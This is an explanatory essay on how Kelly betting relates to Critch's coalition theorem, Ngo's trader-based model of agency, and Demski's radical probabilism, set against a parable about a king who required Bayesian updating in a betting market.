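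Another reader imagined one agent certain that every coin lands heads and another certain of tails. A bookmaker can take any amount of money from such a pair. Anyone who bets at all, even on gravity not vanishing tomorrow, therefore belongs to some group that is sure to lose money, and could avoid this only by never betting alongside such agents. Demski objected that the two agents are irrational, since they give zero probability to things that could happen and can lose without limit. The reader replied that the problem would remain even if the agents had finite budgets and a tiny doubt. A third reader imagined sharing a betting hall with a rich idiot who accepts every bet. The bookmaker could then cover any bet by making the opposite one with the idiot, but at most this would show that the reader should bet against the idiot too.

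Demski's suggestion that partners should already have bet with each other leads to the same remedy. If Alice buys from Bob at 0.60, she expects to gain 0.20 per ticket and he expects 0.30, whereas the bookmaker offered them 0.05 each. Once they have made their full Kelly bets, the bookmaker can no longer profit from their disagreement. Alice still thinks the harvest has a 0.8 probability of failing, but she will have 80 if it fails and only 30 if it doesn't. With logarithmic utility, an extra coin matters less to her when she is rich, so she would now pay at most 0.60 for another ticket. Bob, who would be poor if the harvest failed, won't sell another for less than 0.60. To an outsider who sees only their trades, they seem to share a probability of 0.60, which is the apparent common prior of a "Critch coalition".

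The Dutch book therefore gives partners a reason to trade, but no reason to think they should have started with the same beliefs. Demski also defended a weaker version of the common prior assumption, in which rational agents may begin with different priors but would come to agree once they learned each other's. A reader had argued that adopting someone else's prior would only expose him to losses. Demski replied that this isn't always so, because one person may think another knows more and would then gladly adopt their beliefs. Alice and Bob have not come to agree, and Critch's theorem is about people who know each other's beliefs and still disagree.

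### Can influence be a stake?

Demski's post about influence grew out of Garrabrant's private conjecture that certain "nice" agents would make Kelly bets with their influence. Demski didn't believe it at first, but then saw that it followed from Critch's result. If coalition weights and money in Kelly bets both change by Bayes' law, then one can describe coalition members as making Kelly bets with their weight. If Alice has a weight of 0.6 and Bob 0.4, a failed harvest changes their weights to 0.8 and 0.2.

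This puzzled Demski because he could see no selfish reason for such bets. He argues in *Kelly *is* (just) about logarithmic utility* that the best reasons for using the Kelly formula all imply, at some point, that the bettor's utility is logarithmic in money. Utility is rarely logarithmic in coalition weight. In Critch's cake example, the robot splits the cake at every weight between 1/3 and 2/3, so a party gains nothing from a small increase in weight unless it crosses the upper end of that range, where the gain is large. A selfish bettor should ignore the small changes and compete over the tipping points, but the Kelly formula does not account for either. Demski concluded that the bets must be altruistic, made to keep the whole coalition Pareto-optimal.

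A commenter replied that ordinary self-interest was enough, and used the cake example to show it. Suppose half a cake were worth more than 20. Before they see the colour, Alice and Bob each expect 27 from the bet, so they prefer it to a split as long as half a cake is worth less than 27. If the cake turns out red, the weights move to 0.9 and 0.1. Giving all of it to Alice then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, and splitting it scores whatever half a cake is worth. The robot therefore stops making the bet once half a cake is worth more than 27, which is also when Alice and Bob would stop wanting it.

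The commenter also explained why influence differs from money. The weight Bob keeps after losing reflects how badly he was willing to let the robot treat him in a case he thought unlikely, and isn't compensation for the loss. Some changes in weight don't affect what the robot does, but they are harmless. Demski agreed that he had been confused, since a bet that is a Pareto improvement is by definition one that no party would selfishly object to.

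The Kelly formula correctly describes how the weights move, but it doesn't explain why anyone agrees to the policy. Each agent agrees because they expect, by their own beliefs, to do better, and they don't need any particular attitude to influence itself. Demski had already warned in *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!* against carrying the analogy back to money. He wrote that coalition weights are more like exchange rates and that nobody spends them to get things done.

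### Selves, factions and a vote on values

Garrabrant later gave a separate argument for Kelly betting, which applies even to a single bet and does not assume that money has logarithmic utility. He treats a person's possible future selves as shareholders. The Alice who will live through a failed harvest owns 80% of the money, because Alice thinks a failed harvest is 80% likely, and the Alice who won't owns 20%. Each stakes her whole share on the world she lives in. Together they bet on both sides, which is the Kelly bet. If bookmakers charge a fee, betting on both sides is wasteful, so Garrabrant has the selves bargain over the savings. The logarithm enters his argument here, because the standard rule he uses for fair bargaining maximises the expected logarithm of what each self receives.

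With Kelly betting, a group bets like one person who trusts its members in proportion to their money. Suppose an outside market offers tickets at 0.50 for or against a harvest failure. Alice has 60 and stakes 36 on failure, while Bob has 40 and stakes 16 against it, for a net bet of 20 on failure. Carol, who has 100 and thinks Alice is right with probability 0.6 and Bob with probability 0.4, also stakes 20 on failure. If the harvest fails, Alice and Bob have 96 and 24, and Carol has 120 and trusts them in the same proportion, 0.8 to 0.2. If everyone instead staked all their money on the outcome they thought likelier, Carol would bet 100 on failure, while Alice and Bob's net bet would still be 20. Garrabrant compares all-in betting to majority voting, where a slim majority within a faction can swing its whole bloc, and Kelly betting to proportional representation.

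Richard Ngo, who works on theories of intelligent agency, uses such traders to model a single mind. In his sketch, which he calls messy and hacky, they bet on what the agent will observe next, bid for control of its actions, and vote on what it should value. They earn money from accurate predictions and from actions that bring reward, and they spend it on bids, votes and computation. Hanson's futarchy also separates betting on beliefs from voting on values, but Ngo's traders buy their votes with their winnings, so those who predict or act well come to dominate the agent's values. Critch derived a similar shift in influence from an agreement between the parties, whereas Ngo builds it into the rules.

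One commenter on Ngo's model worried that a rich trader could vote to reward an easy task and then stay rich by performing it. Ngo replied that rivals would bid up the price of controlling the agent's actions, and that each additional vote could carry less influence than the last. Another commenter pointed out that a trader that profits from predictions and also controls actions would gain by causing chaos that only it could foresee.

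## Must the individual bettors follow Bayes' law?

A market of Kelly bettors moves money between its traders by Bayes' law, however the traders arrive at their beliefs. Suppose Alice has 60 and thinks the harvest will fail with probability 0.8. Before the bet, without any news, she rechecks her reasoning, finds a mistake and lowers her probability to 0.5. Bob still has 40 and still says 0.3, so the price is now 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.42. If the harvest fails, Alice's share of the money rises from 60% to 0.30/0.42, or about 71%. A Bayesian who started with 60% trust in her would now give her view the same 71% weight. But Alice's change of mind before the bet was not a Bayesian update, because she had observed nothing new.

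The King's Law forbids second thoughts like these. Demski's case for allowing them is in "Radical Probabilism", his earlier essay on LessWrong.

### What Jeffrey kept and what he dropped

The essay takes its name and most of its ideas from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Demski breaks the view that every rational change of belief is a Bayesian update into five assumptions:

1. A rational agent has different beliefs at different times.
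2. At any one time, those beliefs obey the laws of probability.
3. Only observations give the agent a reason to change them.
4. The agent is certain of whatever it has observed.
5. An observation doesn't change the probabilities conditional on it. Demski calls this rigidity.

If a farmer becomes certain that the shoots are thin, and the probability of a shortage given thin shoots stays at 50%, then the probability of a shortage must become 50%. Jeffrey kept only the assumptions that beliefs change over time and are coherent at each moment. Demski replaces the other three assumptions with the requirement that nobody can make a Dutch book against the agent.

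Jeffrey was uneasy about treating evidence as certain. Someone who sees a cloth in dim light may become 80% sure that it is red without being certain of anything that would explain the 80%. Suppose 90% of the red cloths in the shop are wool, and 40% of the others. Jeffrey's rule averages the Bayesian answers for red and not red, weighted by 80% and 20%, so the probability that this cloth is wool becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. In a dialogue Demski wrote for the essay, a defender of Bayes' law insists that the viewer must have observed something for certain, perhaps the light reaching the eye. Jeffrey replies that the retina processes the light before sending any signal, and that every nerve after that adds noise.

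Jeffrey's rule is still rigid, since it leaves the share of wool among red cloths at 90%. Jeffrey didn't think the rule was compulsory either. Demski calls a change that also alters the conditional probabilities a "fluid update". A farmer makes one in March if he realises, just by thinking, that late sowing also produces thin shoots, and so lowers the chance of a shortage given thin shoots from 50% to 35%.

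Demski says he can hardly imagine caring about any of this if there were no uncertainty about mathematics. Before anyone has calculated the 87,653rd digit of π, it is sensible to give a 10% probability to its being a 7. After working with a formula for an hour, a trader might be 95% sure. The trader could try to satisfy the King by registering a plan to move to 95% if the calculation gives a 7. But the result of the calculation is also a mathematical fact, so a perfect Bayesian couldn't be uncertain about it either. With this kind of uncertainty, even the assumption that beliefs are coherent at each moment holds only roughly, as Demski concedes about logical induction.

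### When can a bookmaker exploit a change of mind?

The usual argument for updating by Bayes' law is a Dutch book spread over time. The farmer gives thin shoots a probability of 32%, and a shortage a probability of 50% if they appear. Suppose he will instead jump to 70% when he sees them, and a bookmaker knows this. In March the bookmaker buys a ticket on a shortage from him for 0.50, with the deal cancelled if the shoots are normal. He also sells the farmer, for 0.064, a ticket that pays 0.20 if the shoots are thin. The farmer finds both prices fair.

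If the shoots are normal, the farmer has lost 0.064. If they are thin, the bookmaker sells him back the shortage ticket for 0.70. The farmer loses 0.20 on that ticket and collects 0.20 on the other, so his net loss is again 0.064.

The bookmaker needed to know in March which way the farmer would go wrong. If the farmer were as likely to end up at 30% as at 70%, buying at 0.50 would be a gamble. Demski points out that losing money to a bookmaker who knows something you don't doesn't make you irrational. He takes the argument to show only that people who know how they will change their minds should plan to do it by Bayes' law, or by Jeffrey's rule if their observations are uncertain. It doesn't apply to Alice, who could not have foreseen her sleepless night.

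One reader asked about a much bigger bookmaker who works out what kind of reasoner he is facing. Demski answered that logical induction allows for this, since its market has to withstand every trader with an efficient strategy. Another reader complained that the whole approach depends on what an agent could fairly have known, and that replacing this with what the agent actually believed only moves the problem. The complaint has some merit, because Alice can use the Dutch book test to learn which patterns of belief to avoid, but not to decide what to conclude.

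### What still binds a free thinker

Alice can't revise her beliefs in a direction she already expects. Suppose she gives the harvest a 30% chance of failing, but expects that after a week's thought she will on average say 40%. A bookmaker buys a ticket on failure from her for 0.30. He also sells her, for 0.40, a promise to pay whatever price she puts on that ticket next week. A week later, he sells the ticket back to her at her new price and uses the money to keep his promise. He gains 0.10 whatever that price is. Her present belief must therefore equal the average of the beliefs she expects to hold later.

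She must also settle on a belief eventually, because otherwise a trader could keep buying from her when her price is low and selling back when it is high. Following Bayes' law doesn't guarantee that she will settle. Demski imagines a Bayesian who thinks a coin lands heads either 1/3 or 2/3 of the time, but the coin is fair. Whenever the numbers of heads and tails are equal, the two hypotheses are equally probable, and the next toss moves their probabilities to 1/3 and 2/3. The numbers keep becoming equal again, so the probabilities never settle. In a market, the hypotheses would be two stubborn traders passing the same money back and forth, and a newcomer who always put the chance of heads at 1/2 would eventually take nearly all of it.

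A Bayesian can repair this by adding the fair coin to the prior. Demski's Jeffrey then proposes a coin that lands heads 5 times, tails 25 times, heads 125 times and so on, and the Bayesian has to add that too. Demski doesn't know who would win this game. He suspects that any prior general enough to settle in every case would be either impossible to compute or "really dumb". His own proof that beliefs must settle is for logical induction, where a trader may risk holding a losing ticket. He refers readers to a different proof, by the statistician Sandy Zabell, for other versions of radical probabilism.

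Good calibration also requires more than Bayes' law. A trader who keeps records like the Fool's can profit from a badly calibrated agent, but he risks money on each bet, so this isn't strictly a Dutch book. Demski admits that he hasn't shown Bayesians to be badly calibrated. Some priors may lead to good calibration, but he knows of nothing in the classical theory that explains how to construct them.

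These rules allow some strange changes of belief. Demski says a radical probabilist wouldn't take a pill that rewrites their opinions at random, because they trust a good reasoning process and not simply whatever they will believe next. When a reader asked how this followed from the axioms, Demski answered that it didn't and was his own interpretation of them.

### The numbers by Mulberry road

The computer scientist Judea Pearl and Jeffrey recommended a way of using evidence that you can't describe, which Demski calls virtual evidence. In Demski's example, you wonder whether aliens made an ancient artefact, and you start with odds of 3 to 1 that humans did. A metallurgist runs tests you don't understand and says the results are four times as likely if the metal came from Earth. An anthropologist says the style is half as likely if humans made it. If the two judgements are independent, you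 can multiply 3 × 4 × 1/2 to get odds of 6 to 1, or about 86%, that humans made the artefact. You don't need a prior probability for the test results to do this.

Because this method only multiplies, it gives the same result whatever order the evidence arrives in, whereas Jeffrey's rule can give different results. Suppose two neighbouring farms both fail with probability 40%, neither fails with probability 40%, and each fails alone with probability 10%. If you use Jeffrey's rule to raise the first farm's chance of failure to 60%, and then the second's to 60%, the first ends at 62% and the second at 60%. Reversing the order swaps these figures. If you instead multiply each farm's odds of failure by 3/2, both farms end at 66% in either order.

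Demski returned to the subject in February 2025 with "Judgements: Merging Prediction & Evidence", which LessWrong lists under radical probabilism. One reader valued its use of a prediction market analogy to show that evidence and hypotheses are the same kind of object and differ only in degree.

The Fool's tree turned the outcasts' reasoning into evidence admissible under the Law. The Fool only had to register a prior in which the harvest fails with probability 60% if the tree gives 60%, and likewise for every other number.

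One can represent almost any change of belief as conditioning on some proposition, perhaps one the agent has never thought of. Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, explains a theorem by Persi Diaconis and Zabell that, when there are finitely many possibilities, this can be done if and only if the change doesn't raise any probability from zero. Suppose a trader goes from 30% to 60% on a failed harvest for no reason she can state. Suppose also that a note is certain to appear on the tree if the harvest will fail, and appears with probability 2/7 if it won't. The note's total probability is 0.3 + 0.7 × 2/7 = 0.5, and the chance of failure given the note is 0.3/0.5 = 60%. Someone who saw only her probabilities could suppose that she had read such a note.

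The King also wants plans in advance, which is more demanding. Huttegger proves that a whole set of possible later beliefs can come from conditioning only if the present belief is a weighted average of them. A trader at 30% who may end at 60% or 10% meets this condition, with weights of 0.4 and 0.6, but one who may end at 60% or 40% does not, because both are above 30%. The bookmaker imposed the same restriction on Alice's week of thought.

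Passing the test doesn't make a change of belief reasonable. In an example that Huttegger adapts from the philosopher Kevin Dorst and others, an agent will hold one of two opinions tomorrow, and whichever she holds, she will be 90% sure that she holds the other. Something is clearly wrong with her, yet her change from an even prior fits the conditioning model. The propositions in the model may be only mathematical devices. Huttegger therefore treats the existence of such a model as, at best, a necessary condition for rational learning. Similarly, if the Fool's comrades had posted the results of dice rolls, the Law would have allowed him to bet on them, though he would have lost his money in the market.

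A reader wanted to count virtual evidence as an ordinary event. Demski agreed that one can always do so, but said that one then chooses the event to fit a change in belief already made, so Bayes' law no longer produces the new belief.

Philosophers still disagree about this. Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, rejects rigidity for reasons unrelated to mathematics. Al, Betty and Cleo each toss a coin, and you learn that Al's or Betty's landed heads. Bayes' law puts the chance of three heads at 1/6. That is right if you read a sign saying that those two coins didn't both land tails. But suppose you see one of the two land heads and can't tell whose it is. The other is still a fair toss, so the chance that both landed heads is 1/2, and the chance of three heads is 1/4.

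A Bayesian will reply that you learned more than the bare statement, and that conditioning on "the coin on the left landed heads" also gives 1/4. That reply seems entirely adequate here. Yablo's argument is stronger when the extra evidence is hard to put into words, such as two brief glimpses of what may or may not be the same coin. He thinks a Bayesian can nearly always invent evidence that yields the desired answer, but he calls this a "just-so story" and doubts that it helps anyone decide what to believe. Unlike the Fool, who had a real tree to read, a trader who invents the note afterwards gets no guidance from it.

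### Could a better prior do the same work?

Another reader of "Radical Probabilism" thought Demski was attacking a straw man. The reader argued that a sensible Bayesian who doubts their eyes conditions on having received a signal that the cloth is red, rather than on the cloth being red, and that their prior includes the ways such signals go wrong.

Schwarz (2018), in *Imaginary Foundations*, works out a version of this for a robot looking at a coloured cloth. The robot gives red, green and blue a probability of 1/3 each, and expects a certain signal from its camera with probability 1/4 if the cloth is green and 1/8 if it is red or blue. After receiving the signal, it raises the probability of green to 1/2 and lowers the other two to 1/4 each. The signal can be a bare tag such as "A", so the robot needs no theory of its own wiring. If it looks again from the same spot, it expects the same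 tag and barely changes its mind. Jeffrey's rule can't explain why the second look counts for so little, because it takes the new probabilities for the colours as given. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap put this difficulty to Jeffrey in 1957, and Schwarz says Jeffrey never solved it. On Schwarz's model, the robot's beliefs about the cloth usually follow Jeffrey's rule, while a larger set of probabilities behind them follows Bayes' law.

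For perception, this answers much of what Jeffrey says in the dialogue. Demski replied that the prior would then have to model every fault in the senses and memory, and that the usual guarantees for Bayesian learning require the real world to be among its hypotheses. But he told the reader that his real disagreement was about logical uncertainty. A logical inductor finds its new prices by balancing the demands of all its traders at once, and more than one set of prices may balance. It receives no signal whose probability anyone could have estimated beforehand. It could condition only on the new prices, which are what the update was meant to produce. The reader accepted that this case was different.

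### Was it the rule or the paperwork?

The parable makes the Law look worse than the argument alone would. One commenter objected that the story doesn't separate the harm of requiring Bayes' law from the harm of the bureaucracy that enforces it. Demski agreed and said the allegory would have been stronger if he had connected the two. He had been thinking of an AI whose code is strictly Bayesian. The paperwork stands for the time such a program spends calculating fully coherent probabilities. The traders who leave stand for useful models it discards, such as those that correct calibration errors but make no predictions themselves.

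This explains the allegory, but the events in Estimor are not a fair test of Bayes' law. Most of the traders left because the Law was a burden, so their departure is little evidence of how well they would have done under a less burdensome version. The Fool's success is better evidence, because he carried the same burden and still outbid the honest Bayesians, although Demski chose that outcome when he wrote the story.

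Another critic thought the King had misunderstood his problem, because betting is a contest and Bayesian reasoning wasn't designed for dealing with opponents. The critic said the King should have turned to mechanism design, the study of rules under which self-interested people produce a good result. The critic also denied that whatever wins a zero-sum game must be a good way for a group to form beliefs. Demski answered that compulsory Bayesianism would be a bad idea even without the paperwork. He didn't claim that prediction markets were perfect, but he regarded their non-Bayesian traders as one of their strengths, and he asked what mechanism the critic would prefer.

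### Would Bayesian bettors win anyway?

The King of Ludos proposed to settle the question by seeing who makes money. The mathematics of Kelly betting supports Demski's view that Bayesians have no built-in advantage in such a contest, because it rewards accurate probabilities however a trader reached them. Suppose tickets on a digit of π being 7 cost 0.10. A small trader who calculates a 95% probability multiplies their money by 9.5 if the digit is a 7, while a trader who stays at 10% gains nothing. If the first trader has miscalculated and the digit is not a 7, they lose about 94% of their money.

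But this doesn't show that free thinkers will win. Someone who changes their mind on a whim is just as free as someone who finds a mistake. And if a Bayesian's prior matches the real frequencies, nobody with the same information can expect to outperform them. The reader who defended noisy signals made a similar claim, that Bayes' law is the best policy for a given prior. Demski replied that this holds only if all information arrives as propositions that one learns for certain, and if the prior gives some weight to a hypothesis close enough to the truth. Neither side has a theorem about which traders end up rich in a market of real people, who have limited time and imperfect priors.

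It might not be possible to tell from the final balances who was a Bayesian. If a trader forecasts each year's harvest from earlier harvests by any fixed method, the trader's probabilities can be multiplied along every possible run of harvests to form a prior. A Bayesian with this prior would make the same forecasts and end up with the same money. The trader and the Bayesian can differ when tickets stay on sale for a long time and the trader changes price without any news. Demski thinks forecasters should be judged over the whole time that tickets are on sale. A program that proves each theorem one step before the market settles it would look perfect at settlement, but would be useless to anyone who had consulted it earlier.

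Winnings also can't show which bettor is right if a bet never settles. Demski says two logical inductors may disagree forever about a sentence that nobody can prove or refute, even if one of them has thought for far longer. Bets on the grain harvest settle every year, so the King risked little by trusting his market on them.

Critch's theorem leaves out changes of mind like Alice's, an omission he called a "major shortcoming" of his framework. He told Filan that no physical agent is really a Bayesian, since being one takes infinite computation, and that when you think longer and revise your prior, you are "changing which Bayesian agent you are".

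In this respect, his contract resembles the King's Law. The robot that divides the cake needs Alice's and Bob's beliefs in advance and follows those beliefs afterwards. Suppose Alice signs when she is 90% sure of a red cake, then decides that night that red has only a 40% chance. The robot will still give her the whole cake if it is red and nothing if it is green, which she now values at 0.4 × 30 = 12 instead of 27. She would rather have half, but Bob still expects 27 from the deal and has no reason to release her. In a betting hall she would have lost whatever she had already staked, but she could have based her next bet on her new belief.
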